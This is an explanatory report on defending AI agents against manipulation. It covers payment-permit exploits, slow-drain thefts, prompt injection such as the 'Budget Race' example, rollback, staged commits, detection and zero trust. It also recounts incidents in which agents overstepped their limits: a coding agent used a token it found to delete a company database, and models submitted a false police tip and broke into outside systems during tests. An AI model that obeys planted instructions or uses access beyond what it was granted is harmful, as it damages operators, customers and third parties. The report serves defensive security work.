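Suppose Bean & Byte asks the wallet to sign a *permit* instead of a direct transfer. The permit names the shop, the amount is 25 USDC and the deadline is Friday, so every detail on the screen matches the user's instructions. But a permit creates an allowance that the shop can draw on later, and the deadline applies only to submitting the permit to the blockchain. Once the permit is submitted, the allowance has no expiry date. Whoever controls the shop's key, including a thief who steals it months later, can send the money to any address. You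 et al. suggest the more accurate label "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

One test used a permit for 285.09 USDC. Its deadline was about 31 hours after signing, and the user's mandate expired after 46 hours. The simulated attacker submitted the permit immediately, waited, and took the money almost 32 days after the signing. The permit had passed three ordinary defences: a comparison of the displayed details, a list of approved addresses, and a trial run of the payment. The trial run detected no problem because signing a permit doesn't change anyone's balance.

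You et al. call everything that a holder could do with a signed object its *authority closure*. They prove that a payment is guaranteed to stay within a user's mandate only if the signed object fixes three things: who receives the money, how much can move in total, and when it can move. A permit fixes only the total. USDC also supports a signed transfer that fixes all three, so a wallet that serves agents can require that format and reject permits.

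A checker called Closure works out what a signed object would allow and compares this with the mandate. In a test on 2,130 generated objects, it rejected all 1,680 that could break the mandate and accepted the other 450. Of the rejected objects, 265 had passed both the comparison of details and the address list. Closure takes a few millionths of a second for each decision.

Thirty of those 265 were pairs of payments for a single purchase. If a payment seems to have failed, an agent may sign a second one while the first is still valid, and the merchant can then collect both. Each payment is within the cap, but the user pays twice. A wallet can prevent this by giving the retry the same serial number as the original, so the blockchain accepts only one.

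You et al. also tried Closure with the standard x402 software. The buyer had approved up to 25 USDC per checkout at one shop, the payment software had its own limit of 40 USDC, and the wallet held more than enough. Closure allowed a 25 USDC purchase but refused a demand for 26 USDC from the same shop and one for 25 USDC payable to someone else. The payment software's limit alone would have allowed both refused payments.

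The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the same team wrote the checker and most of the attacks. It is somewhat reassuring that a separate program, which composed its own attack sequences, found no way to break a mandate with anything Closure had accepted. You et al. generated the faulty payments themselves, so nobody knows how often real agents produce them.

Their test also shows why the form of a payment can matter more than the amount. Some tokens are divided into millionths and others into much smaller units, so a conversion error can make an amount a trillion times too large. An exact payment of that size fails because the wallet doesn't hold enough money, but an allowance with the same error lets a thief empty the wallet. Operators can limit this damage by keeping only a small balance in an agent's wallet.

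### Capping the loss on each trade

A cap on spending doesn't suit an agent that exchanges one asset for another. It might legitimately trade $10,000 at a time, many times a day, as long as it gets about $10,000 back each time. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, therefore limits how much value disappears. For each transaction, software outside the model calculates

L = value sent out − value received − payments to approved payees

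V = value sent out − payments to approved payees

where L is the unexplained loss and V is the amount at risk. The software approves the transaction only if

L ≤ s × V + f

and

losses so far in the session + L ≤ session budget

In the tests, s was 3%, f was $25 and the session budget was $5,000. If the agent sends $10,000 of one token and gets back $9,800 of another, it loses $200. The limit is 3% of $10,000 plus $25, or $325, so the trade goes ahead. If a fake exchange returns only $100, the loss is $9,900 and the software blocks the trade. Paying $10,000 to an approved supplier counts as no loss, but each payee has a separate cap.

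Prices move, so the software requires a trade to stay within the 3% loss limit at every price within 0.5% of the quoted one. It therefore refused three honest trades of more than $100,000 that would actually have lost between 2.2% and 2.6%, but would have exceeded the limit at the worst prices in that range.

A payment can also become harmful after the check. The software first runs each transaction on a copy of the blockchain to see what it would do, but an attacker may change something before the real transaction executes. For example, the owner of a token may raise its transfer fee. Ghosh therefore attaches conditions to the transaction, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive. If the result breaks any condition, the wallet cancels the whole transaction. In 50 test scenarios with a late change, no attacker gained anything. The same software without the conditions failed in all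 50.

Adding a language model as a reviewer did not solve this problem. In one attack, the owner of an exchange waited until after the check to replace its code with a version that stole the money. The reviewer approved two of five such trades when it saw only the requests, and all five when it also saw a preview of the results. The preview was accurate when the software made it, but the owner changed the code afterward.

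An audit found another mistake in an early version, which recorded the amount the agent meant to pay an approved payee instead of the amount that arrived. If a token charged a fee on each transfer, an attacker could take part of the payment without the software recording any loss. The corrected version checks how much the payee receives. In ten scenarios without that check, the attacker took between 30% and 90% of every payment.

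Overall, Ghosh's software stopped 131 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of 120 honest ones. A fixed list of approved contracts and recipients stopped 71% of the harmful scenarios and allowed 83% of the honest ones. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so the individual failures are more informative than the totals.

### Many small thefts under the cap

All nine attacks that got through were slow drains, in which an attacker's exchange underpaid the agent by about 1.8% on each of 20 to 30 trades. On a $10,000 trade the loss is $180, well under the $325 limit, and no check on single transactions could distinguish it from an ordinary bad price.

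Only the session budget stopped the drain. At $180 a trade, the software allows 27 trades and refuses the 28th, which would bring the total loss to $5,040. In Ghosh's tests, the attacker took $4,530 to $4,760 with the budget in place and $5,700 to $10,800 with no defence. The saving looks modest because the attacks were short. A drain of 200 such trades would cost $36,000 without a budget and less than $5,000 with one.

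A session budget resets with each new session. An attacker who can start ten sessions a day could take almost $50,000 a day from an agent with a $5,000 session budget. The operator therefore needs a daily cap on losses across all sessions, at least when outsiders can start sessions by sending an email or opening a chat.

A session budget also blocks some honest transactions, because ordinary fees and price movements use it up. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each, and 183 of the 200 went through. The budget refused nine, in three of the five sessions, after the agent had made between 23 and 31 transactions. Ghosh suggests that the budget should grow with the volume of trade. That would help a busy agent, but a thief can then raise the budget by making the agent trade more. For each trade, the budget would have to grow by less than a thief can skim, and probably by not much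 more than normal fees.

Small thefts are possible in ordinary shopping too. In research by Louck, Dvir and Stulman (cited in You et al.), an agent manipulated a cart while staying within the limits the user had approved. If the user allows $25 for coffee and a suitable bag costs $15, a manipulated agent can choose a $25 bag from the same shop. The user loses $10, and every mandate is still valid. A tighter limit reduces the loss but makes the agent more likely to fail to complete a legitimate purchase. Comparing a sample of purchases with other prices would catch the overcharging without blocking any purchases.

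### Budgets that count too late, or twice

A cap needs an accurate running total, which is hard to keep. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents spent more on language models than their operators intended. The incidents involved 21 software frameworks for building agents. The money went to model providers, not thieves, but a budget for purchases can fail in the same ways.

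One user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days while the agent was stuck in a loop. A daily cap of $20 would have limited the bill to $80. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. In every case Khan found, at least one user had paid for the overrun before anyone prevented it, partly because Khan was collecting overruns. Khan also looked for projects with known budget problems, so the catalogue shows that the failures recur but not how common they are.

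Some operators cap the number of steps an agent can take because their framework has no spending cap. Steps vary too much in price for this to work well. When Khan tested frameworks with step limits against a fixed dollar cap, spending exceeded the cap by as much as 1,395%.

Other tools do count money, but only after each call to the model has returned, so they let through the call that breaks the budget and refuse the next one. This hardly matters when a call costs a few cents, but counting afterwards can't stop an agent with $50 left from placing a $5,000 order.

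Khan's remedy is to reserve money before each call. The software sets aside the most the call could cost, and refuses the call if the budget is too small. When the call finishes, the software returns whatever is left over. Card issuers do much the same when a hotel places a hold on a guest's card.

Nobody knows in advance exactly how much text a model will produce, so Khan's default method reserves four to six times the real cost. A sixfold reserve would block a $1 call when the budget has $5 left. The method is also unreliable for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, because that reasoning can exceed the limit on visible output. Purchases are easier to cap because the seller normally states the price before the buyer pays.

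A budget can also fail when several agents share it. Suppose an agent with $10 left gives work to two helpers. Both read the balance at the same moment, see $10, and spend $8 each, for a total of $16. Khan reproduced this kind of failure with an unprotected counter, which overspent in all 30 runs.

A lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and update the balance, prevented the overspending in all 30 runs. Khan's own budget software also prevented it in every run. It is written in the programming language Rust, and a program that tries to copy a budget won't compile. This protection doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to use a lock.

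The operator can also divide the $10 in advance, giving each helper $5. This is simple and safe, but one helper may run out while the other has money to spare. Giving each helper its own $10 cap would repeat the problem of Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents, which all kept to their own limits but together spent far more than the firm's limit.

### An injection that spends the budget first

Even an accurate budget can be used up by the wrong action. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses a small example called Budget Race. A user has an agent that can send one message per task, and she asks it to reply to a meeting request with her calendar. The incoming email contains an injected instruction to send the attacker a password reset code that the agent also holds. If the agent obeys the injection before it sends the reply, sending the code uses up the budget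 and the software blocks the reply. The cap limits the harm to one message but doesn't stop the attacker from getting the code.

The shop's daily refund cap failed the same way in the three-day burst, when thieves used up most of it before honest customers could.

Dongol's example counts messages instead of money, but the remedies also apply to spending caps. One is to have the agent use up its budget before it reads anything from outside. If the agent has already sent its one permitted message, a later injection cannot make it send another. Dongol used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that this works against every injection that tries to send a message.

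An agent can make a payment before reading new messages only when the payment doesn't depend on their contents. It can pay the month's rent before opening the inbox, but it has to read a complaint before refunding the customer. For refunds, the operator could reserve part of the daily cap for customers whose returned goods have already reached the warehouse. Thieves could still exhaust the rest of the cap, but they would not delay those refunds.

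Human approval can fail in a similar way. If the user approves the email tool, the approval works like a budget of one message, and an injection can use it up before the agent sends the user's message. Dongol shows that approving the exact message fixes this. An injected request then goes through only if it is identical to the approved message, and the user's message still gets sent as long as the agent doesn't obey injections forever. An attacker who can observe the precise timing may still learn that the injected text matched the approved message, because the message goes out early.

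For payments, this means a person should approve "pay $412 to this supplier for this invoice" rather than "make one payment of up to $500". With the vaguer approval, an injection could use the one allowed payment to send $500 elsewhere, and the software would then refuse to pay the invoice.

Dongol's proofs cover leaked information, not stolen money, and only for agents that fix their plan before reading outside content. An agent that decides each step as it goes has no fixed plan to put the honest payment first. Its operator can still require exact approval for payments, but a person must then review each one. At the shop's assumed cost of $8 per review, that is worthwhile for a $5,000 invoice but too expensive for a $10 refund.

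## Which actions must be reversible, and how soon must a compromise be noticed?

Spending caps limit what a manipulated agent can lose, and an operator can sometimes recover part of the loss by undoing the agent's actions. This only works if someone notices the compromise while the actions can still be reversed. If a hosting company keeps backups for six days, staff can't use them to repair damage they find on the seventh. An operator deciding which actions must be reversible therefore also has to consider how quickly it notices a compromise.

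Suppose half of all compromises come to light within two days, and that a hidden compromise is equally likely to come to light on any given day. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and

share caught in time = 1 − 2^(−window ÷ median detection time)

With a three-day window, the operator catches 1 − 2^(−1.5), or about 65%, of compromises in time. The share depends only on the ratio of the window to the median, so either doubling the window to six days or halving the median to one day raises it to 87.5%. To catch 95%, the window has to be 4.3 times the median, or 8.6 days here. If staff need a day to carry out the undo, the three-day window shrinks to two days and the share falls to 50%.

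The formula assumes that every compromise is eventually noticed. If one in five never is, only 52% are noticed within the three-day window, and a longer window can't raise that share above 80%.

The window also helps against a thief who keeps stealing. Suppose the patient thief takes $1,900 a day from the shop, just under the unused part of its daily cap. With a median detection time of two days, the average loss is about $5,500. If the shop can reverse the last three days of refunds when it notices the theft, the average permanent loss falls to about $1,900.

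### Four kinds of action

Actions differ in what an undo requires.

| Kind of action | Example | What an undo requires |
|---|---|---|
| Freely reversible | Editing a draft that has saved versions | Restoring an earlier version |
| Reversible at a cost | Deleting a file that has a nightly backup | Losing any work since the backup |
| Reversible only with someone else's consent | Paying by card, or by instant transfer | A decision by the bank, or the recipient's agreement |
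| Irreversible | Disclosing a secret | No undo exists |

Reversing a card payment or an instant transfer depends on someone else, but the operator has a much better chance with a card payment because a bank can rule against a dishonest shop, usually up to a few months later. Someone still has to bear the loss. The recipient of a fraudulent instant transfer is the thief, who won't agree to return the money, so an operator should treat instant transfers as irreversible.

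*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a similar five-level scale, from actions that change nothing to irreversible ones. It sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone has recorded its earlier state in full, the operator can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

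They applied the scale to 536 tools available through MCP, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they provisionally labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the provisional labels on only half of them. Where Sufi disagreed, the new rating was usually stricter. The 148 included nearly all of the 31 tools first labelled exactly restorable, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. The 57% is therefore uncertain, but exact restoration seems to be rare.

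The same action can also be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost the text in a richer editor. An operator should test that an undo works on its own systems before relying on it.

### Why a disclosure can't be undone

Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. The closest one can get to undoing a leak is to make the secret worthless, for example by changing a leaked password. That works only if nobody has used the password yet, and many secrets can't be replaced. A customer can't easily change a home address and can't change a medical history at all.

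The protection has to come earlier, from limits on what the agent can read and where it can send things. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for software that runs agents' actions, suggests replacing sensitive details, such as access keys, with placeholders before the model sees them, so that it can't reveal the real ones.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for agents that have read private data. The rule treats any tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of older tests, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have paused that action in all 29 attacks, while a simpler rule that pauses only actions that change something would have paused it in 18.

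The other 11 attacks depended on fetching web pages. An agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address it requests, even though fetching a page looks like harmless reading. Across 1,209 honest runs, the simpler rule needed 1,895 approvals and the stricter one needed nine more. The recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They show what the rule would have paused, but not what the agent would have tried next.

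### How to make an action reversible

In 2024, Patil and colleagues argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check its code beforehand. They therefore proposed letting agents act first and letting people undo the results. Software can sometimes make an otherwise irreversible action reversible, for instance by copying an email before the agent deletes it. For actions that still can't be undone, they recommended restricting the agent's permissions to limit the possible damage.

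The simplest way to undo an agent's changes is to restore a *snapshot*, a copy of the files saved before the agent acted. But this can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit, and then restored the snapshot. The colleague's work was lost in all eight tests. A more careful method compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file for a person to fix when they were on the same line. The longer a compromise goes unnoticed, the more legitimate work there is to lose or to separate from the agent's edits, even if the snapshot survives.

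An operator also has to restore the agent itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. Both kinds of restoration matter after an injection, since planted text left in the context could mislead the agent again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together. It also gives the agent information from its previous attempts. This is useful after an ordinary mistake, but after an attack it might reintroduce the planted instruction.

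A *staged commit* avoids the need for an undo by holding the agent's changes until software has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system.

1. When the agent edits or deletes a file, the software changes a private copy and leaves the real file alone.
2. When the agent sends a message or makes a request that affects an outside service, the software puts it in an outbox without sending it.
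3. The software records where each result came from, such as a summary based on a log that contained a password.
4. Before anything takes effect, it checks all the changes and messages together against the user's permissions and the operator's policy.
5. If they pass, it updates the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards everything.

Checking an agent's steps together catches harm that checking each step alone would miss. An agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain an access key, summarise them, and post the summary to a team channel. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key.

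Chen and colleagues tested an agent on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent did the harm in all 45. Imitations of existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. In all 15 separate rollback trials, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to continue. Standard commands from Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, did so in between 0 and 12 trials, because they missed new files or changed file permissions. Cordon hardly affected success on ordinary tasks. With every risky task approved, the average time rose from 26 to 31 seconds.

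The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues designed both the tasks and the defence. The result also depends on the policy. In one case, Cordon discarded a cleanup because it would have deleted more files than the policy allowed, so an attacker who deleted fewer files at a time might have succeeded. Staging is also awkward when an agent needs a reply to continue, because nobody can answer a message they haven't received.

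An operator can get some of the same benefit by waiting. If software holds each payment for three days before sending it, the operator can cancel it during that time without anyone's consent, even if the transfer itself would be instant. Email services that offer to "unsend" a message often work the same way, with a delay of a few seconds. With a median detection time of two days, a three-day hold would let the shop cancel about 65% of wrongful refunds, but honest customers would also wait three days for their money. The shop could instead hold only large refunds or those to new accounts.

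*Soft deletion* applies the same delay to data. When someone deletes a file, the system hides it at once but erases it only after a set period.

If an action has already taken effect, the operator may be able to offset it with a *compensating action*, such as a cancellation or a refund. Database engineers use the term *saga* for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then fails to book a car. The software cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this for agents. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's actions and uses a separate agent to undo them. Compensation often doesn't fully restore the original state. For example, the operator may have to pay a cancellation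 fee.

Reversing an action also requires knowing what actually happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on actions that succeeded but whose confirmation was lost, so the agent saw only an error. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, but recovered from a lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the tasks they could normally complete. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

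The best remedy was to attach a unique key to each request so the server could recognise repeats. This raised recovery from 40% to 100% on subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% on wire transfers, but it didn't help on servers that ignored the key. A compensating refund is also a request, so an agent that loses the confirmation could refund the same customer twice.

### Can the agent repair the damage itself?

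*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether agents notice and fix mistakes. It collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on test tasks and had 12 models continue from just after each one. A full recovery required the model to fix the mistake, avoid other damage, finish the task and, where there was a user, tell them about the mistake.

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with a repair plan. For most models, telling them that they had made a mistake, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Some mistakes were impossible to fix, but even when a fix was known, the best model recovered in only 54% of cases with a plan, in the two test suites it was run on. On tasks that used everyday apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs completed the task but left the original mistake in place, sometimes a duplicate payment.

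Agents that operate a computer through its screen can be even worse at recovery. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), the strongest open-source model restored an earlier state less than 1% of the time. All of these agents were dealing with ordinary errors. An operator has even less reason to trust a compromised agent with the repair, because its context may still contain the attacker's instructions. Software outside the model should therefore do the rollback.

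Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 recorded tasks step by step to see when each mistake became impossible to fix. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself. Another 14 mistakes were still fixable at the end of the task. Noticing a few steps sooner would therefore have made little difference in these tests, because mistakes were usually either impossible to fix immediately or still fixable when the task ended. The sample is small and comes from one set of simulated tasks, but it supports holding irreversible actions before they happen over trying to catch them quickly afterwards.

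### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. No attacker was involved. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the company's whole account with its hosting provider, Railway. It then deleted the volume that held the data with a single request. The backups on the volume also seemed to be gone, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

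Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions requested directly by software took effect immediately. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume this way and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the window applied only to the website.

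PocketOS also heard at first that its data was lost, but Railway recovered it within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway explains in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions by software, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

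The same deletion was therefore reversible if made on the website but, as far as customers knew, irreversible if made through the route that agents use. An operator has to check the reversal window for each route separately and keep backups that the agent has no permission to delete. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata) gives the owner's account of a February 2026 incident in which Claude Code wiped the systems behind an online course platform, along with their automatic snapshots. The owner got the database back about a day later with help from Amazon's support staff. Both companies depended on their provider to recover their data.

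People notice a missing database almost at once, so 48 hours is usually enough. Subtle changes are more dangerous because every clean backup may expire before anyone notices them. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days (*Backups*). If an agent alters some customer records and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup contains the altered records, and the newest clean backup could be 17 days old. After 40 days, only a monthly backup is clean, and it could be 70 days old. After 89 days, no clean backup remains.

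### Alerts, decoys, random checks and automatic stops

An alert is the fastest way to notice a compromise, but compromises are so rare that most alerts will be false. The shop has about 10 successful frauds in every 100,000 conversations. If an alert went off for 90% of frauds and 1% of honest conversations, staff would get about 1,000 false alerts a month and nine real ones. Few people would keep reading them carefully. The shop would do better to reserve alerts for events that are rare in honest use, such as several refunds with the same unusual phrasing.

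Alerts are also more useful when they include a way to undo the action. When someone deletes a volume through Railway's website, the company emails the owner a link to restore it. For an agent's actions, this email should go to an inbox that the agent can't read or delete from.

A *decoy* is something that no honest task requires, such as a fake access key or an invented customer record, so any use of it is strong evidence of trouble. The PocketOS agent searched for a token and used the one it found. A decoy token nearby might have set off an alarm, though the agent could still have picked the real one. Decoys don't help against a thief who asks the agent for a refund, because the agent doesn't have to search for anything to grant it.

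Random checks are better at catching the patient thief, who needs 19 refunds of $100 to take $1,900 a day. The formula for an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts also gives the shop's chance of catching at least one of many wrongful refunds. If the shop checks 5% of refunds at random and staff recognise every wrongful refund they check, it has a 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%, chance of catching the thief on the first day and an 86% chance by the end of the second. If staff recognise only half, the chances fall to 38% and 62%. A thief who takes a single $100 refund has at most a 5% chance of being caught.

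People are too slow to stop some compromises, however good the detection. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so only software could have intervened. An automatic stop can block payments, deletions and outgoing messages while letting the agent continue to write drafts and look things up. A false alarm then disrupts less work than a full shutdown would, so the operator can set the stop to trigger on weaker evidence.

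### When to stop a possible slow thief

Ordinary variation can hide a small, steady theft. Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, model an account holder who suspects such a thief but doesn't know whether one exists. The account holder sees only

change in balance = ordinary fluctuations − money stolen

and uses it to keep updating the probability that there is a thief. At any time, the account holder can pay a fixed cost M to shut out the thief, if there is one. For an agent's operator, M would be the cost of suspending the agent and reviewing its work. The thief can see the ordinary fluctuations and chooses how fast to steal.

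In the model, suspicion grows with the square of the expected rate of theft, so a thief who steals a tenth as fast creates suspicion a hundredth as fast. Suppose the shop's honest refunds average $4,000 a day with a standard deviation of $600, and it raises the alarm when total refunds are three standard deviations above normal. It would notice a theft of $1,900 a day in about one day, but it would take about 90 days to notice a theft of $190 a day, and by then it would have lost $17,000. A three-day reversal window would recover less than $600 of that.

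The shop can notice the slower theft much sooner by tracking something that varies less. If it compares refunds with the goods customers sent back, most of the variation from legitimate refunds disappears. With a standard deviation of $60 instead of $600, it would notice that theft in about a day as well.

The account holder's best strategy depends on how expensive it is to stop the thief. If M is small enough, the account holder should follow a fixed rule and stop once the probability of a thief gets too high. The dividing line is

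M = √π ÷ (2√r)

where r is the rate at which both sides discount future money, and M is measured in units of the typical fluctuation over one period. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the line is at about four times the typical yearly fluctuation. Above it, Ekström and colleagues find a solution only by letting the account holder stop partly at random. This makes intuitive sense, because a thief who knows exactly when the account holder will act can steal until just before then. The model assumes that a thief is either present from the beginning or never appears, which real attackers rarely oblige. But it gives operators a good reason to vary the timing of expensive reviews.

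### Choosing which refunds to audit

Insurers face a similar problem with fraud, because they can't afford to investigate every claim. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) works out which claims an insurer should investigate. Each claim comes with warning signs that the claimant can't fully control. The insurer ranks combinations of signs by how much more common they are in fraudulent claims than in honest ones, and investigates every claim above a cutoff.

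Suppose that 1% of refund requests are fraudulent, and that one combination of signs appears in 20% of fraudulent requests and 1% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a request with those signs has a 17% chance of being fraudulent. For a $100 refund, an $8 review saves $17 on average, so the shop should do it. A weaker combination might appear in 8% of fraudulent requests and 1.5% of honest ones, which gives a 5% chance of fraud. The $8 review would then save only $5 on average, for a net loss of $3.

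Dionne and colleagues show that some of these unprofitable audits are still worth doing because they deter other people from attempting fraud. Xu and colleagues' rule that a review must pay for itself doesn't count this deterrence. But the insurer has to stick to the policy, which is difficult because a manager who looks at each audit separately will see a waste of money and be tempted to cancel it. Investigators whose pay depends on how much fraud they find will be tempted to do the same.

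It is doubtful how much of this deterrence carries over to agents. In the model, people who are caught pay a fine, and many have scruples. Without a fine, only certain detection will deter someone with no scruples. Anonymous attackers are close to that case, but their attempts do cost them something. With a $200 refund cap, an attempt on the shop earned a thief $4 on average and cost $3. If the shop caught a quarter of wrongful refunds before the money left, average earnings would fall to $3 and the attack would no longer be profitable.

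Attackers can also easily send an agent many test messages to learn which warning signs it looks for, and they control the wording completely. The shop should give more weight to signs that are harder to fake, such as the age of an account or a courier's delivery record, and keep checking some ordinary-looking requests at random.

### A false tip to the police

Detection is needed even when there is no attacker. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

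Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic could withdraw the tip, but if detectives had followed it up, nobody could have given them back the time or undone the false hope it gave the victim's family.

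Keeping records doesn't guarantee quick detection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts. Anthropic looked through 141,006 test runs in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and the earliest break-in dated from April, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (2026).

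If 81 days were a typical detection time, an operator would need a reversal window of almost a year to catch 95% of such errors in time. Few actions outside the operator's own systems stay reversible for that long. A better safeguard for a form on a stranger's website is to hold it in an outbox until something other than the agent has checked it. An outbox would also have held the forms in another case that Anthropic disclosed. Anderson reports that a model submitted those forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before that step.

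## How can one compromise be kept from spreading?

An attacker who controls an agent can use it to reach passwords, files and other agents, each of which may give access to more. How far a compromise spreads depends on what the agent can reach, which the operator largely decides before any attack. Security teams have long dealt with the same problem in computer networks, usually by assuming that an attacker is already inside.

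### From guarding the perimeter to expecting intruders

Companies used to protect their networks mainly at the edge, with a firewall between the internal network and the internet. The computers behind the firewall largely trusted one another, so an attacker who got past it, for instance by emailing an employee a malicious attachment, could then move easily from machine to machine. In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, proposed abandoning the idea of a trusted internal network and called the alternative *zero trust*.

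*Assume breach* means designing a system as if an attacker were already inside part of it. Microsoft used the phrase for its cloud services, where by 2014 one team of employees attacked the company's live systems while another practised detecting and removing the attackers. It later made "assume breach" one of its three zero trust principles, along with verifying every request and granting only the access a task needs.

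The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standard description of zero trust, *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), in 2020. Under zero trust, nobody gains access just by being on the company's network. A *policy decision point* approves or denies each access request, and a *policy enforcement point* in front of the resource carries out the decision. For an agent, the natural enforcement point is the software that executes its tool calls.

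In their 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US agencies CISA and the NSA, tell operators to apply these principles to their agents. The main practical rules for agents are as follows.

| Rule | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | A calendar agent can read the meetings of the person who asked, but nobody else's |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent gets a key for one task, and the key expires when the task ends |
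| Segmentation | Support, billing and refund agents run in separate environments with separate keys |
| Logging | Software outside the agent records its actions where the agent can't edit them |
| Rehearsed response | Staff practise stopping an agent, cancelling its keys and clearing its memory |

The guidance gives hypothetical examples of what happens without these rules. In one, an agent that installs software updates can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence. In another, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker takes over its scheduling component, uses the old permissions to manage customers' accounts, and then moves on to the billing and refund agents.

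NIST is preparing security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, and its cybersecurity centre plans to study how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions, according to CDO Magazine (2026). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and researchers told NIST. Several wanted at least one layer of fixed rules enforced outside the model. Others, including the identity company Okta, wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity that operators can revoke at machine speed. Okta would benefit from selling such identities, but an operator whose agents share one identity can't cut off a compromised agent without stopping the rest. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended mechanisms for interrupting or halting agents.

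The comparison with networks holds well for keys and permissions, which work the same way whoever uses them, but less well for the intruder. A network intruder usually needs a foothold, such as a hidden program, which defenders can find and remove. An attacker who plants text can send another email, because the weakness is in the model.

Agents are easier to clean up in one respect, because ending a session discards everything the agent has read, including the injection, unless the agent has saved the injection in a memory that later sessions load. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor and advises operators to log every write to memory as a security event.

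### Calculating a blast radius

An operator calculates an agent's blast radius by listing each tool, the worst thing an attacker could do with it, and the data or money within reach. The table lists these for a procurement agent like the one in the Australian guidance, using invented amounts.

| Tool | Worst use on its own | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared inbox | Brings in planted instructions | 30,000 old messages |
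| Send email | Sends false orders in the firm's name | Every supplier and employee |
| Read contracts | Brings confidential terms into the conversation | Prices from 400 suppliers |
| Edit contracts | Changes prices or bank details | 400 contracts |
| Approve payments | Pays an approved supplier for goods nobody ordered | $20,000 a day |

A combination of tools can do much more harm than a single tool. An agent that can read contracts and send email can tell one supplier what its rivals charge. If the payment software takes its list of approved bank accounts from the contracts, an agent that can edit contracts and approve payments can add a thief's account and then pay it. The daily cap still applies, but the list of approved accounts no longer protects the firm. If detection takes three days, the firm could lose $60,000 to a thief, rather than to an overpaid supplier that might return the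 money. Removing the agent's permission to edit contracts would prevent this and would cause little disruption if contracts rarely change.

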